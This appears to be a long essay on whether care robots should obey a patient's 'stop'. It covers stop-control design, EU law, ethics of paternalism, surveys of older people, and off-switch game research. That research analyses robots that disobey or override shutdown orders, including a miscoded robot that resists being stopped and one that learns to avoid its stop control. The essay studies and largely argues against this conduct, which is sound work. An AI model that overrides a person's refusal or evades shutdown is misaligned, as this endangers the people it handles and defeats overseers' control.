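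Suppose a stronger successor can sense the man's position and takes 20 seconds to move him from the bed to the seat. For the first two seconds his weight is still on the mattress, so if he says "stop" the robot can stay where it is and then slide its arms out. If he says it at six seconds, he is in the air, four seconds from the mattress and 14 from the seat, so the robot slows down, keeps hold of him and turns back, saying "I'm taking you back to the bed". If he says it at 16 seconds, the seat is nearer, so the robot finishes the transfer and then stays still.

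If he shouts "my arm's caught", continuing to move him may injure him. The robot should hold him still with the power on and loosen its grip on that arm before continuing to the bed or seat. The harm from freezing depends on what is wrong, so a designer can't set *D* once for the whole lift.

The robot should also call a carer as soon as he objects, and a second "stop" should not cancel the call. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged robot for older adults whose stop command similarly halts all movement but leaves any emergency alert running. For power failures, the lift needs brakes that hold by themselves and a way for a carer to lower him by hand. Under the Mims test, a patient had to prove that stopping was medically possible, but with a lifting robot, the designers largely decide in advance whether it is possible.

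### What the rules require, and who holds the button

Three sets of rules are relevant to such a machine in Europe. One is ISO 13482, a 2014 international standard for the safety of personal care robots, including those that physically assist or carry people. It covers emergency and protective stops, and ISO has been preparing a broader edition for service robots. The standard is voluntary, and it excludes medical devices, so it may not apply to a stretching arm that a company sells as a treatment.

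The EU's Machinery Regulation is binding and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires most machines to have emergency stops that people can see and reach quickly. These stops must end the danger as fast as possible without creating a new one, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. The Regulation also says that people on board lifting equipment should generally be able to control its movement, and that their controls take priority over all others except the emergency stop. This principle applies well to the man in the lift, although the rule itself suits a work platform better than a pair of robot arms.

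Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people an organisation assigns to oversee an AI system the Act classes as high-risk be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. As *ARC-2* stresses, the system must then halt "in a safe state", so cutting a robot's power while it is lifting someone would not be enough. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Which date applies to a care robot, if either does, depends on how the law classifies it.

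Article 14 gives the stop control to the overseer, who in a care home would normally be a member of staff. It neither requires nor forbids a second control for the resident. Many existing robots have no stop control for the person they assist. In the study of users with quadriplegia, the stop button was on the robot's head, where a researcher or caregiver could press it.

*Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a workshop in which a dancer moving alongside a robot arm depended on someone else to stop it. A second person watched with her hand over a red button. When the robot began to behave strangely, the dancer drew in their arms and glanced at her. Seven seconds later the robot arm swung towards the dancer's legs, and the power went off. Soft furniture that the organisers had put behind the dancer for safety may have made it harder to get away. A night carer responsible for 30 residents would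 not be watching as closely as this operator was.

A lifting robot should have two stop controls. The person being lifted should have a voice command, squeeze grip or hand button that sends the robot to the nearest safe stopping point, so that they can use it in a panic without any risk of being dropped. The carer's control should bring the robot to a powered standstill, for when the robot itself has gone wrong and its route to the bed is no longer safe. Neither person should be able to cancel the other's stop by pressing "continue".

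## Whether a machine should override a refusal on its own judgment of welfare

A stop button is of little use if the software treats a press as only one factor in deciding whether to stop. A capable system could recognise the word "stop" and have a safe way to lower the patient's arm, yet keep stretching it because it calculates that the patient will be better off. When the refusal is clear and the machine can stop without injuring anyone, the only remaining reason to continue is the person's own good.

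### Putting autonomy before safety

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, argue that a care robot should normally put its user's autonomy first, even when it conflicts with safety. They wrote for ACCOMPANY, an EU-funded project that adapted a robot called Care-O-bot as a home companion for frail older people. They list six values for such a robot to promote: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness.

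Sorell and Draper start from the fact that an older person is still an adult. Forgetful or clumsy people in their forties run their own lives and make their own mistakes, so anyone who wants to treat an 85-year-old differently has to show that age has removed the ability to decide. Frailty doesn't remove that ability. If a woman would rather be bruised for a week than use her walking frame, the robot should not interfere, and she should be able to switch off its reminders. Sorell and Draper accept that a fall does more damage at 90 than at 45, but they want a high threshold for interfering because a very cautious safety regime would leave her with almost nothing to decide.

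They also separate autonomy, which means choosing for oneself, from independence, which means being able to carry out the choice without other people's help or permission. A looser shoulder would make the stroke patient more independent, since they could dress alone, but forcing them to stretch it would take away their autonomy. A company could therefore truthfully say that its robot promotes independence even if the robot forces people to do their exercises.

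Their main exception is a user who tells a lifting robot to drop them over a high balcony. The robot should not comply, even if the request is competent, because it would normally have no way to tell. This is a poor precedent for ignoring "stop", though a manufacturer might cite it as one, because the balcony robot declines to do something to a person, while the robot in the shoulder case would keep doing something to a person who has refused. Being unable to tell whether someone is competent is a reason not to drop them, and also a reason not to keep pulling their arm. The title of *When Robots Say No* (2025), a benchmark for "ethical disobedience", fits the balcony case much better than the shoulder case, where the patient says no.

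Sorell and Draper are less firm about rehabilitation, where physiotherapists coax patients through uncomfortable movements and sometimes coerce them. They suggest that whether a robot may do the same may depend on what the person agreed to when it arrived. Such an agreement could justify reminders, or a robot that leaves a cup on the table for a user who can reach it. It falls well short of justifying a robot that grips someone's arm after a refusal. That would treat the agreement as a self-binding directive, even though it lacks the independent check and expiry date that a credible one needs.

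### Limiting autonomy now to protect it later

Jenkins and Draper (2015), in *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship*, conclude that carers may limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. They discussed four scenarios with groups of older people and carers in three countries. In one, Marie, 78, resists a robot's efforts to get her moving so that her leg ulcers will heal. If the ulcers get worse, she may become less mobile and have fewer choices about how she lives. By similar reasoning, ten minutes of unwelcome stretching could let the stroke patient dress without help for years.

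"Autonomy" can mean having many options or having authority over one's own body. Treatment may give a person more options later, but forcing it on them takes away their authority now. If extra options could justify that, forcing almost any effective treatment on someone would count as protecting their autonomy, because illness and death also remove options. The principle would then permit everything that hard paternalism permits.

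The argument also depends on a forecast of benefit. That forecast is weak for the shoulder, because stretching achieved little in the pooled trials. The expected benefit may be larger for Marie's ulcers, but a robot also has more ways to address them without using force.

None of the four scenarios involves a robot physically holding someone. The robots prompt Marie, introduce a lonely man to an online fishing forum, refuse to cooperate with a woman who is rude to her carers, and let a man play poker while keeping quiet about his falls. A conclusion drawn from these cases may support a persistent reminder or a report to a nurse, but not a robot that keeps holding someone who has asked it to let go. Jenkins and Draper want people to negotiate the terms of a robot's use in advance, and suggest that older people periodically revisit their decisions about sharing information.

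### Choices that may not be voluntary

Soft paternalism is easier to justify, because it doesn't involve overruling a considered choice. In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill describes a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him, because the man wants to cross the river, not fall into it. Once he knows about the danger, he can generally decide for himself whether to take the risk.

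The passer-by grabs the man to gain time, whereas a machine that is stretching or washing someone gains time by stopping. To defend carrying on, a soft paternalist would have to show both that the "stop" was less than voluntary and that pausing to check would do serious harm. Both will rarely be true if the machine can halt safely.

The woman with dementia is different, because waiting an hour may not restore her ability to decide. Soft paternalism then supports letting somebody decide for her, but not necessarily the machine washing her. To justify letting the machine decide, one would have to show that it estimates her welfare well enough to be trusted. AI researchers have studied when that would be true.

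### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for a person, but which is unsure what that is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Switching off is worth 0. Acting is worth *U*, which may be positive or negative, and only the person knows which.

Suppose the shoulder robot is considering one more minute of stretching. It estimates a 75% chance that the minute is worth +4 to the patient, and a 25% chance that it is worth −8 because the joint is inflamed. The patient knows which is true.

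| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Goes ahead without asking | 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = +1 |
| Switches off | 0 |
| Lets a patient who always chooses well decide | 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = +3 |

Deferring to the patient gains 2 points, even though the robot's best guess is that the stretch will help, because the patient stops the stretch in exactly the cases where that guess is wrong. If the robot were certain of the stretch's effect, it would gain nothing by deferring.

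Real patients make mistakes. If this one makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth (1 − *e*) × 3 − *e* × 2, or 3 − 5*e*, which is better than going ahead only while *e* is below 40%. If the robot is instead 95% sure that the minute will help, the limit falls to about 10%. With a patient who is wrong one time in five, the more confident robot would carry on after being told to stop, because it would still put the chance of harm at only 17%.

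Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a smoother model, in which people err more often when little is at stake, and find the same pattern. The robot has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident or the person becomes less reliable. Making the robot less confident than the evidence warrants does not solve this, because it then does less good, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

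Their example of an unreliable person is a toddler alone in a self-driving car. Giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. They add that this reasoning clearly would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. That exception covers the man in the lift and probably the stroke patient. The woman with dementia is closer to the toddler, but she is not in danger if a robot puts down a sponge, whereas the child is in danger if the car halts in traffic.

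The game also gives going ahead the same value, *U*, whether the person allowed it or the robot bypassed them. This difference matters a great deal in care, where acting without permission may legally be battery rather than treatment. A designer could add a penalty for overriding the person. In the example of the confident robot, continuing after "stop" has an expected value of about 1.9, so any larger penalty would make it let go. But a big enough benefit would still outweigh the penalty, as in the earlier formula for halting, so it is better to remove "go ahead" from the robot's options once a capable adult has refused.

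### When inferring beats obeying

A robot that works with the same person every day can learn from that person's past orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what the person wants and acts on the estimate. They proved that if the person is not perfectly rational and the robot's model is right, the second robot does better by sometimes disobeying.

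For example, a patient might want to finish every session but panic on one morning in five and say "stop" without meaning it. A robot that always obeys would do what the patient wants on 80% of mornings, while one that has learned the pattern would ignore every "stop" and do what the patient wants every morning.

The result changes if the joint is inflamed on 30% of mornings and the patient really does want to end the session on those days, but the robot has no way to measure inflammation. The patient's orders are still right 80% of the time. The robot has learned that this patient usually wants to finish, so it treats each "stop" as a slip. That makes it right on only 70% of mornings, so it would do better to obey.

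Milli and colleagues found this reversal in simulations. Robots whose models lacked something the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features made robots more obedient, which is a much safer mistake. Milli and colleagues look forward to robots that decide intelligently when to follow orders, but say that robots should err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable.

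It also proposes checking the robot's model during a trial period, in which the robot obeys every order and records how often its own estimate would have led it to disobey a first order. Frequent disagreement suggests the model is missing something, so the robot stays obedient. A care home could keep the same kind of record for each new resident and have a person look into every disagreement.

The perfect score in the first example also overstates the robot's success, because it counts a morning as a success if the session ended as the patient wanted and ignores whether the patient wanted a machine that overrides them. Dax Cowart was glad to be alive but still objected to his forced treatment. By the paper's reasoning, a robot that can't represent that objection is missing a feature.

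### What happens when the robot is wrong

The case for letting a robot weigh a stop order depends on the robot having roughly the right values. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen if it doesn't. His robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal chances. One robot in ten has a programming error that flips a sign, so it values the −50 outcome at +54 and takes the risky action whatever the person orders. The disaster happens in 5% of cases. Averaged over all cases, this is a loss of 2.5 points, which is larger than the game's maximum possible gain of 2.

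Adding a shutdown order does not help if the robot can weigh the order against its own estimate, because a faulty robot still expects a large gain from carrying on. If engineers hard-wire the robot to halt on command, a cautious person can get an average of +0.9, because the working robots carry out the safe action and the faulty ones switch off. A shoulder robot could have this kind of error if its designers had scored rising resistance in the joint as progress. A plain stop circuit would protect the patient from the error, which would still affect a robot that interpreted "stop" for itself.

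Carey adds that even a hard-wired stop fails if the robot can avoid situations where the person can use it. A robot that is rewarded for finishing sessions might learn to begin before the patient has picked up the squeeze grip. Engineers can prevent that by locking the arm until the grip is in the patient's hand.

Other replies weaken the assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original statistical assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will. *Human Control* (2023) gives a set of conditions under which a system that learns people's values will shut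 down when it should. One condition is that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, but a frightened patient may ask for one every day.

A different problem arises when the person and the machine each know something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which one its code is compatible with.

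| Computer | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 (crash) |
| New system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always asks, the pair can average at most 1. If it asks only about the new code and runs the old code without asking, because a mistake there is mild, they average 1.75. So a well-meaning assistant can have a reason to act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

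Knowledge is split the same way in care. The robot has force readings and a record of past sessions, and the patient knows how the arm feels. But Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side can pass on everything it knows, the other can make the decision alone without loss. A robot can easily tell the patient that the joint has moved as far as yesterday and that 40 seconds remain, but the patient can't pass on the pain itself. So the robot should report and the patient should decide. The proof requires complete communication, though, and a robot that reports only the encouraging readings would be steering the patient.

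*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that technical methods for making AI systems accept shutdown impose a high "safety tax" in lost performance, and questions whether the risk justifies it. When a shoulder robot obeys a request to stop, the loss is small because it amounts to some unfinished stretches.

### Sedation and dementia

The formal results favour overriding people whose choices are unreliable, so a robot's judgment ought to be most useful when a person is sedated or has dementia, though it is also hardest to check in those cases. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot could eventually gain more by disobeying a less rational person, but it took longer to learn what that person wanted because their orders were poorer evidence.

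The first shoulder robot estimates a 75% chance that the stretch helps. If a sedative makes the patient choose wrongly 45% of the time, that error rate is above the 40% limit, so the robot continues despite a "stop". But if the true chance that the stretch helps is 70%, the limit is about 46% and the robot should let go. An error of five percentage points in the robot's estimate is therefore enough to make it wrongly override the patient, and no manufacturer could show that its estimate for a particular drowsy patient at a given time is accurate to within five points.

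Sedation also weakens the evidence that might correct the robot's estimate. A drowsy patient grimaces less, pulls away more weakly and speaks less clearly, so the robot may become more confident while the patient is in more danger. Some sedatives stop people from forming memories, so the patient can't complain afterwards either. But most sedatives wear off, so if the robot can halt safely, it can wait and ask again when the patient is awake.

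Because dementia does not wear off, the woman in the bath may never be able to explain her "no". The robot can measure whether her skin is clean much more easily than how frightened she was or whether her hip hurt when the sponge reached it. Fear and pain are the missing features that make a robot disobey too much. Her pushing may be the only sign of them, and a robot that has classed her as irrational will discount it.

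The models also assume that there is one set of preferences to discover. She has at least two, reflected in her old horror of being dirty and her present fear of the wash. A system trained on her daughter's account of her would learn the first, and one trained on her behaviour would learn the second. More data would not settle which should count, because that is the question Dworkin and Dresser disagree about.

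This doesn't mean she should stay dirty. The off-switch game has only two players, but in a care home the robot can stop and call a carer. Sorell and Draper limit their framework to users with moderate physical disability and nearly complete cognitive functioning, so it doesn't justify a robot deciding for her.

### What AI developers tell their models

Developers of general AI models publish documents on how those models should treat people's wishes. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision of the company's public description of how its models should behave, which is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening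 people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

The new text comes close to answering Milli and colleagues directly. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse". The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and encourage them to reconsider, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision already made. On that principle, a robot could tell the stroke patient that 20 seconds remain, but could not continue just because it expects the patient to be grateful next month.

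The passage's example is a user who might regret sending an angry email. A model that helps with the email is doing what the user asked, and at worst it helps too readily. In the shoulder case, the user wants the model to stop touching them.

It also matters whose instructions count. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it wants its models to follow a chain of command instead of deciding for themselves which instructions to obey, because otherwise the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct an application within them, and users direct the work subject to both. A developer might instruct a care-home robot to complete every wash, and if staff give the robot its tasks, the resident in the bath may not even be its user. The value of care requires attention to the circumstances of the people affected, but this protects the resident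 less than a right to refuse would.

Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it published in January and uses to train its Claude models. Under the constitution, when someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally favour autonomy. Anthropic also distinguishes between itself, the operators who build products on Claude, and the people who use them, so the same gap could affect a resident. More specific guidelines may cover matters such as medical advice, provided they don't conflict with the constitution.

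In 2024 Google DeepMind described AutoRT, a system in which AI models chose tasks for a fleet of research robots. Its safety rules barred the robots from attempting tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances, and a human supervisor with a physical off switch kept them in sight. A ban on touching people would stop a care robot from physically overriding a refusal, but it would also stop the robot from washing anyone.

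The company's 2025 ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models that might steer robots recognise undesirable behaviour, and draws partly on hospital injury reports. In the paper that introduced it, the best set-up agreed with human judgments 84.3% of the time. Foreseeing an injury is useful, but a person may also refuse a wash that is safe.

None of these passages and rules covers a person who pulls an arm away while a machine is handling them. OpenAI's warning about paternalism comes closest. A developer could extend it to care robots with one sentence saying that anyone the robot touches can end the contact, no matter who gave the robot its task.

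### Tests of models that steer robots

Writing down a good principle doesn't guarantee that a machine will behave well. Andrew Hundt and colleagues tested several language models as possible robot controllers in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2025). They gave the models descriptions of people and asked for decisions a robot might make, such as whom to trust or rescue. They also asked the models whether instructions to a robot were acceptable and feasible.

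Every model approved at least one instruction that could cause serious harm. The models overwhelmingly accepted an instruction to take away a person's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane. Someone who depends on a wheelchair would probably regard that as close to physical restraint. Some outputs also labelled "mute" people, but not "able-bodied" people, as untrustworthy. A care robot with this bias could discount refusals from the people who have the most trouble making themselves understood.

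The tests used written prompts, so no robot moved and no disabled person was at risk. The models are several generations old, and current ones may do much better. The results show why developers have to test for this, but they are weak evidence of how often a robot built in 2026 would ignore a refusal.

Researchers could test directly, and at little cost, whether a model overrides "stop" more often for some speakers than for others. They would keep the treatment, the safe way to halt it and the word "stop" the same, describe the speaker as a healthy adult, someone with slurred speech after a stroke or someone with dementia, and count how often the model continued. If the true rates were 2% for one group and 6% for another, about 370 trials per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. They would then need to repeat the test on a robot holding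 a dummy, because a model may answer a question about force correctly and still issue the wrong movement.

### A nurse and a machine

Nurses also judge people's welfare, and the law sometimes lets them act on that judgment even when a patient protests. Sorell and Draper point out that human carers are not obedient servants and have their own ideas about how much help to give. If a robot's judgment became as good as a nurse's, denying the robot the same discretion might seem arbitrary.

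A nurse has no discretion to override a capable patient's refusal, so comparing a machine with a nurse doesn't justify giving the machine that discretion. Professional confidence is also a poor guide to who is right, as Janice Schreiber's obstetrician found when he put off the caesarean she kept asking for. The comparison matters only for patients who can't decide for themselves, and in those cases the machine differs from the nurse in several ways.

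A nurse who holds a woman's hands during a wash can be asked that afternoon what she saw and why she thought it necessary, and she may lose her registration if her answer is bad. A robot can produce a log, which may be more accurate than the nurse's memory, and a language model can produce an explanation, which may not describe what actually caused the movement, but neither has a registration to lose. The people who could answer for the decision are the engineers who set the threshold and the manager who switched the function on, and they were not in the room.

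Robots that run the same model share its errors and its improvements. Suppose 10,000 such robots each meet one refusal a day and wrongly override 1% of them, or 100 a day. Nurses with the same error rate would wrong as many people, but their mistakes would vary, and a colleague might step in. The robots would tend to fail the same kind of patient, perhaps everyone whose speech is slurred. A bad update could raise the error rate in every robot overnight, but a good one could lower it in every robot, which no training course could do for nurses.

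Nurses and machines differ most in how they use force. A nurse gets tired, feels a wrist twist in her hand and sees the face of the person she is holding. She is also not much stronger than many of her patients, so she usually needs help from a colleague, who can object. A machine that can lift 90 kilograms could hold down a frail woman without help, and if engineers trained it as they trained AIREC, it might tighten its hold when she struggled.

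The hardest case for this view is an emergency with no nurse present. A woman who lives alone, confused by a severe infection, keeps pushing away the oxygen mask a robot offers her. The robot should call an ambulance and connect a clinician who can see and speak to her. If nobody answers, there is a real argument for letting it hold the mask in place, since she may die and can't understand that. But her doctor could have written down beforehand whether the robot may do this, how gently, and for how many minutes. The robot would then be following a named person's decision about her, without having to estimate what her life is worth to her.

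## What older people, families and care staff want a robot to do

Doctors and engineers who decide how a robot responds to a patient's refusal are deciding for people who may have their own views. For more than a decade, researchers have described refusals to older people, relatives and care staff and asked how a robot should respond. Most respondents said it should accept the refusal. They disagreed more about what the robot may do before accepting it and whom it may tell afterwards.

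### A resident who refuses therapy

*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) reports interviews and discussions with people at a Swiss nursing home about a planned robot that would find residents, remind them of a therapy session and accompany them to it. The participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders, who would not use the robot themselves.

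If a resident refused to go to therapy, every group thought the resident's decision should outweigh the benefit of the therapy. Every group except the residents also wanted the robot to try to motivate the person first. One therapist said staff always try at least twice, then judge whether another two sentences are worth it, and doubted that a robot could pick up such nuances. Two relatives wanted the robot to be polite but show some authority, whereas residents associated respect with being able to assert their rights.

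The residents may not have minded encouragement. One wanted to be able to trust the robot's decisions, which suggests they hoped it would look after their interests. But the people who asked for the encouragement would not receive it themselves.

Therapists also wanted the robot to notify them of a refusal. Zhong and Schmiedel present this as a compromise, because the robot accepts the "no" and staff can still step in. A resident who has turned down the robot may then have to turn down a therapist, which is harder. But the therapist can find out that the resident slept badly or dreads one of the exercises. The robot should at least tell the resident that it will report the refusal.

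Residents and caregivers disagreed about whether residents should walk back to their rooms alone. Some residents wanted to, one because they did not want to burden the robot. Caregivers worried that some residents cannot judge the danger, and one said that safety comes first. Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that the robot negotiate with the resident, accept their choice and then alert staff. This respects a resident who knows the risk, but the alert is of little use if the resident falls before anyone arrives.

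### Health workers and machines that lift

*Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 298 people with experience of or ties to health care, 152 in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile. Each watched videos of four robots: one that delivered supplies, one that helped patients into bed, one that measured vital signs, and a powered exoskeleton that helped patients walk. They rated each robot on seven-point scales and could add comments.

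Participants rated all four robots well on ethics, but the lifting robot scored slightly lower than the exoskeleton (by 0.32 points) and the delivery robot (by 0.18). They may have preferred a machine that adds to a patient's own movement over one that moves the patient, or they may just have been impressed by the idea of helping someone walk again.

In the comments, one participant feared that patients would lose dignity or autonomy if a machine moved them. Others wanted staff to be able to intervene. Participants in all three countries often doubted that robots should be used in psychiatric or children's care, because patients who did not understand the machine might be frightened or accidentally hurt. The woman with dementia could be frightened or hurt in the bath for the same reason.

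Londoño and colleagues did not ask what the lifting robot should do if a patient said "stop" in mid-air. Someone could rate the robot highly and still expect it to take the patient straight back to the bed, so these ratings are not evidence that people want it to continue the lift.

### Refused medicine

For *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues read 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, a story in which a robot nurse forcibly medicates a patient, and then interviewed them. The most common reactions were aversion and fear. Many residents were so concerned about the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot the nurse was a robot.

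The residents disagreed about whether a human nurse would be better. Some found it more disturbing for a human to use force, because a human would know what they were doing. Many others said a patient could at least ask a human for reasons. A few of the residents who needed the most care reacted less strongly and supposed they would get used to anything. If a care home asked only its most dependent residents, it might mistake their resignation for approval.

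Laakasuo and colleagues also ran four experiments with a total of 2,150 people. In the first, 135 adults at a public library in Espoo, Finland, each read one version of a story set in 2035. A doctor has told a nurse to make sure a patient takes a medicine that the nurse has reason to think is not absolutely necessary. Depending on the version, the nurse is a human or a robot, and either forces the patient to take the medicine or respects the patient's refusal.

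On a seven-point scale of moral approval, readers rated force by the robot about one point lower than force by the human. They rated respecting the refusal equally whether the nurse was a robot or a human. The same pattern appeared in three more experiments, which varied the nurse's competence, whether the patient later died, and whether the supervising doctor was a human or an AI. Readers might have been more accepting of force if the patient had clearly needed the medicine to survive.

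In Robohub's *Survey* (2016), two researchers introduced Annie, an elderly woman living at home who refuses to take her medicine from a care robot. They later presented her case online to people in the United States and analysed 223 responses. Each respondent considered eight non-fatal conditions that Annie might develop without the medicine, and chose which of 12 robot actions were permissible.

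Respondents largely agreed that, whatever Annie's condition, the robot may repeat its request but must not restrain her. For the three most serious conditions, which included acute schizophrenia and severe depression, they accepted that the robot could inform her doctor or someone she trusts. Agreement exceeded 75% for only about half of the combinations of action and condition.

People can also approve of what a carer does and trust the carer less for it. Arriaga et al. (2023) gave 524 people in Portugal and Brazil a story about a patient who refuses medicine. A human or robot carer explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of going without, then accepts the refusal or does not, but never uses force. Participants judged it more morally acceptable to respect the refusal, and saw the carer who did so as warmer but less competent and less trustworthy. A company that adjusted its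 robot to get the highest trust scores could therefore end up with one that resists refusals, against its customers' moral judgment.

### The ACCOMPANY focus groups

ACCOMPANY, the project behind Sorell and Draper's framework, also held 21 focus groups with potential users in France, the Netherlands and the UK. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) reports on these groups. The 123 participants were 55 older people, 30 informal carers such as relatives, and 38 paid carers. They discussed four scenarios, including those of Marie, who has leg ulcers, and Louis, the poker player, who does not want the robot to alert his family when he falls. Jenkins and Draper drew on the same discussions.

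Participants generally put autonomy above everything except, in some cases, safety. One older participant in France said of older people that "if they say no it should be no", as quoted in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*, an earlier paper by Draper, Sorell and colleagues on the older participants alone.

Participants did not object to persuasion itself, but they trusted people more than robots to do it. A human carer could explain, listen and change the plan. Some participants saw a robot's tirelessness as useful, while others feared it would wear Marie down. They worried that she might become dehydrated if the robot tried to make her walk to the kitchen by refusing to fetch drinks. Some imagined the robot turning off her television or standing in front of the screen until she raised her leg, and they disapproved.

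Their comments about pain are the most relevant to the shoulder patient. Some seemed to fear that a robot would force a person through painful movements, which they considered unacceptable even as part of a treatment. Draper and Sorell inferred this from indirect remarks.

Respect for autonomy did not rule out trickery. One older participant suggested pretending to press a wrong button so that Frank, the lonely man, would discover the online fishing forum he had refused to try. Frank is imaginary, and people may approve of tricks on him that they would resent from their own children.

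Some participants also thought that a person who had agreed to have the robot should cooperate with it. Draper and colleagues accept that people have some duty to follow through on care they have sought, but say that neither the robot nor anyone else should compel them. The provider could take the robot away instead. Losing it would matter little to someone with plenty of other help, but someone who would then have to move into a care home might feel they had no choice but to cooperate.

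### When someone else owns the robot

Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) reports a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative, which drew 325 responses and covered two cases. In one, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who cannot fetch things herself, tells her care robot to bring her a drink against her doctor's advice. In the other, Jack, who is severely obese and has had a stroke, tells his robot to bring him junk food.

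More than three quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else did. Almost half of those who said "always" for a patient's own robot switched to "never" if someone else owned it. But respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter.

Emma and Jack are asking for something, not refusing care. A robot's owner may reasonably have a say in what it fetches, but it is much harder to see why ownership should affect whether the robot may keep touching someone. Patients can refuse injections even though the hospital owns the needles. If people did give weight to ownership when someone refuses care, care home residents would lose most, because the home will usually own or rent the robot.

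### Where the groups differ, and the exception for safety

Older people, relatives and staff differ mainly in how hard they would press the person to comply. In the ACCOMPANY groups, older people looked for compromises, such as letting Marie finish her television programme before she walks. If no compromise worked, they tended to let her decide. Informal carers relied on persuasion and accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers preferred to negotiate and conceded least. One paid carer in the UK would have told Louis that fall alerts were the "bare minimum" for continued support at home.

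Paid carers have seen what falls and untreated ulcers do to people, and they have other clients waiting. These are good reasons to listen to them, but they also gain most from a robot that gets people to cooperate. If only a care home's staff chose how often the robot should ask, it would probably be more insistent than residents want.

The ACCOMPANY groups all made an exception for safety. In each group, the predominant view was that the robot should call for help after a fall even if the person had told it not to. Most would give Louis time to get up first, and a Dutch carer suggested an alarm if he stayed in one spot for ten minutes. They would also let him choose whom the robot called. But the Swiss residents who wanted to walk back alone show that people who accept a call for help after an accident may still object to being prevented from taking the risk.

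The exception is also narrower than "safety comes first" suggests. It allows the robot to tell somebody, even against the person's wish for privacy, but not to restrain the person. Respondents in Annie's case likewise accepted a call to her doctor but rejected restraint. Some ACCOMPANY participants would let the family take away Louis's walking sticks, since he could still get about with a frame, but none went further towards physical control.

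These studies show support for a lifting robot that calls a carer as soon as the man it is holding objects, but none for a robot that keeps stretching a patient's shoulder after the patient says "stop" when nobody is in immediate danger.

### What a majority can and cannot settle

Almost all of these people were judging imagined situations, and most of the robots only talked, fetched things or gave reminders. A person who thinks a robot should ask twice before giving up may feel differently when the robot is gripping their arm.

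The samples are also small or unrepresentative. Only five residents took part in the Swiss study. Even if they had been chosen at random and all agreed, as many as 45% of similar residents could plausibly disagree, since five random residents would still all agree about 5% of the time at that rate (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Respondents to the Robohub poll were self-selected. The participants in Portugal and Brazil averaged 39 years old, and only 11.5% had ever needed care at home themselves.

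Draper and Sorell had already argued for putting autonomy first when they helped write the scenarios and analyse the discussions. They had other researchers look for evidence against their interpretation, but acknowledge that building the scenarios around values they had chosen almost certainly biased the results.

People with advanced dementia are largely missing from these studies. ACCOMPANY did not design its robot for them, and some older participants defended the characters' choices because they were "of sound mind", so they might have answered differently about the woman in the bath. The Finnish residents had to follow a story and discuss it, which she probably could not do. Researchers could learn more by watching how people like her react when a machine responds in different ways to being pushed away, provided that someone is there to stop the machine.

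Surveys are still useful for choosing defaults. If most residents want one reminder before the robot accepts a "no" to therapy, one reminder is a sensible default, as long as each resident can change it to none. A manufacturer can also learn from surveys that people will not accept a robot that restrains them.

A robot cannot infer from surveys what a particular person wants when that person has just told it to stop. Suppose 90% of shoulder patients said in a survey that they would like the robot to finish the last 20 seconds of a stretch after they say "stop". A robot that followed the majority would force the stretch on the other 10%, even though it could pause and ask each patient. Even a patient who had answered with the majority could change their mind during the stretch.

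The woman with dementia may be unable to answer such a question. If she can't, the preferences of other people her age are weak evidence of what she would have wanted. Her daughter's knowledge of her should count for more, and so should how the woman reacts when the sponge touches her.

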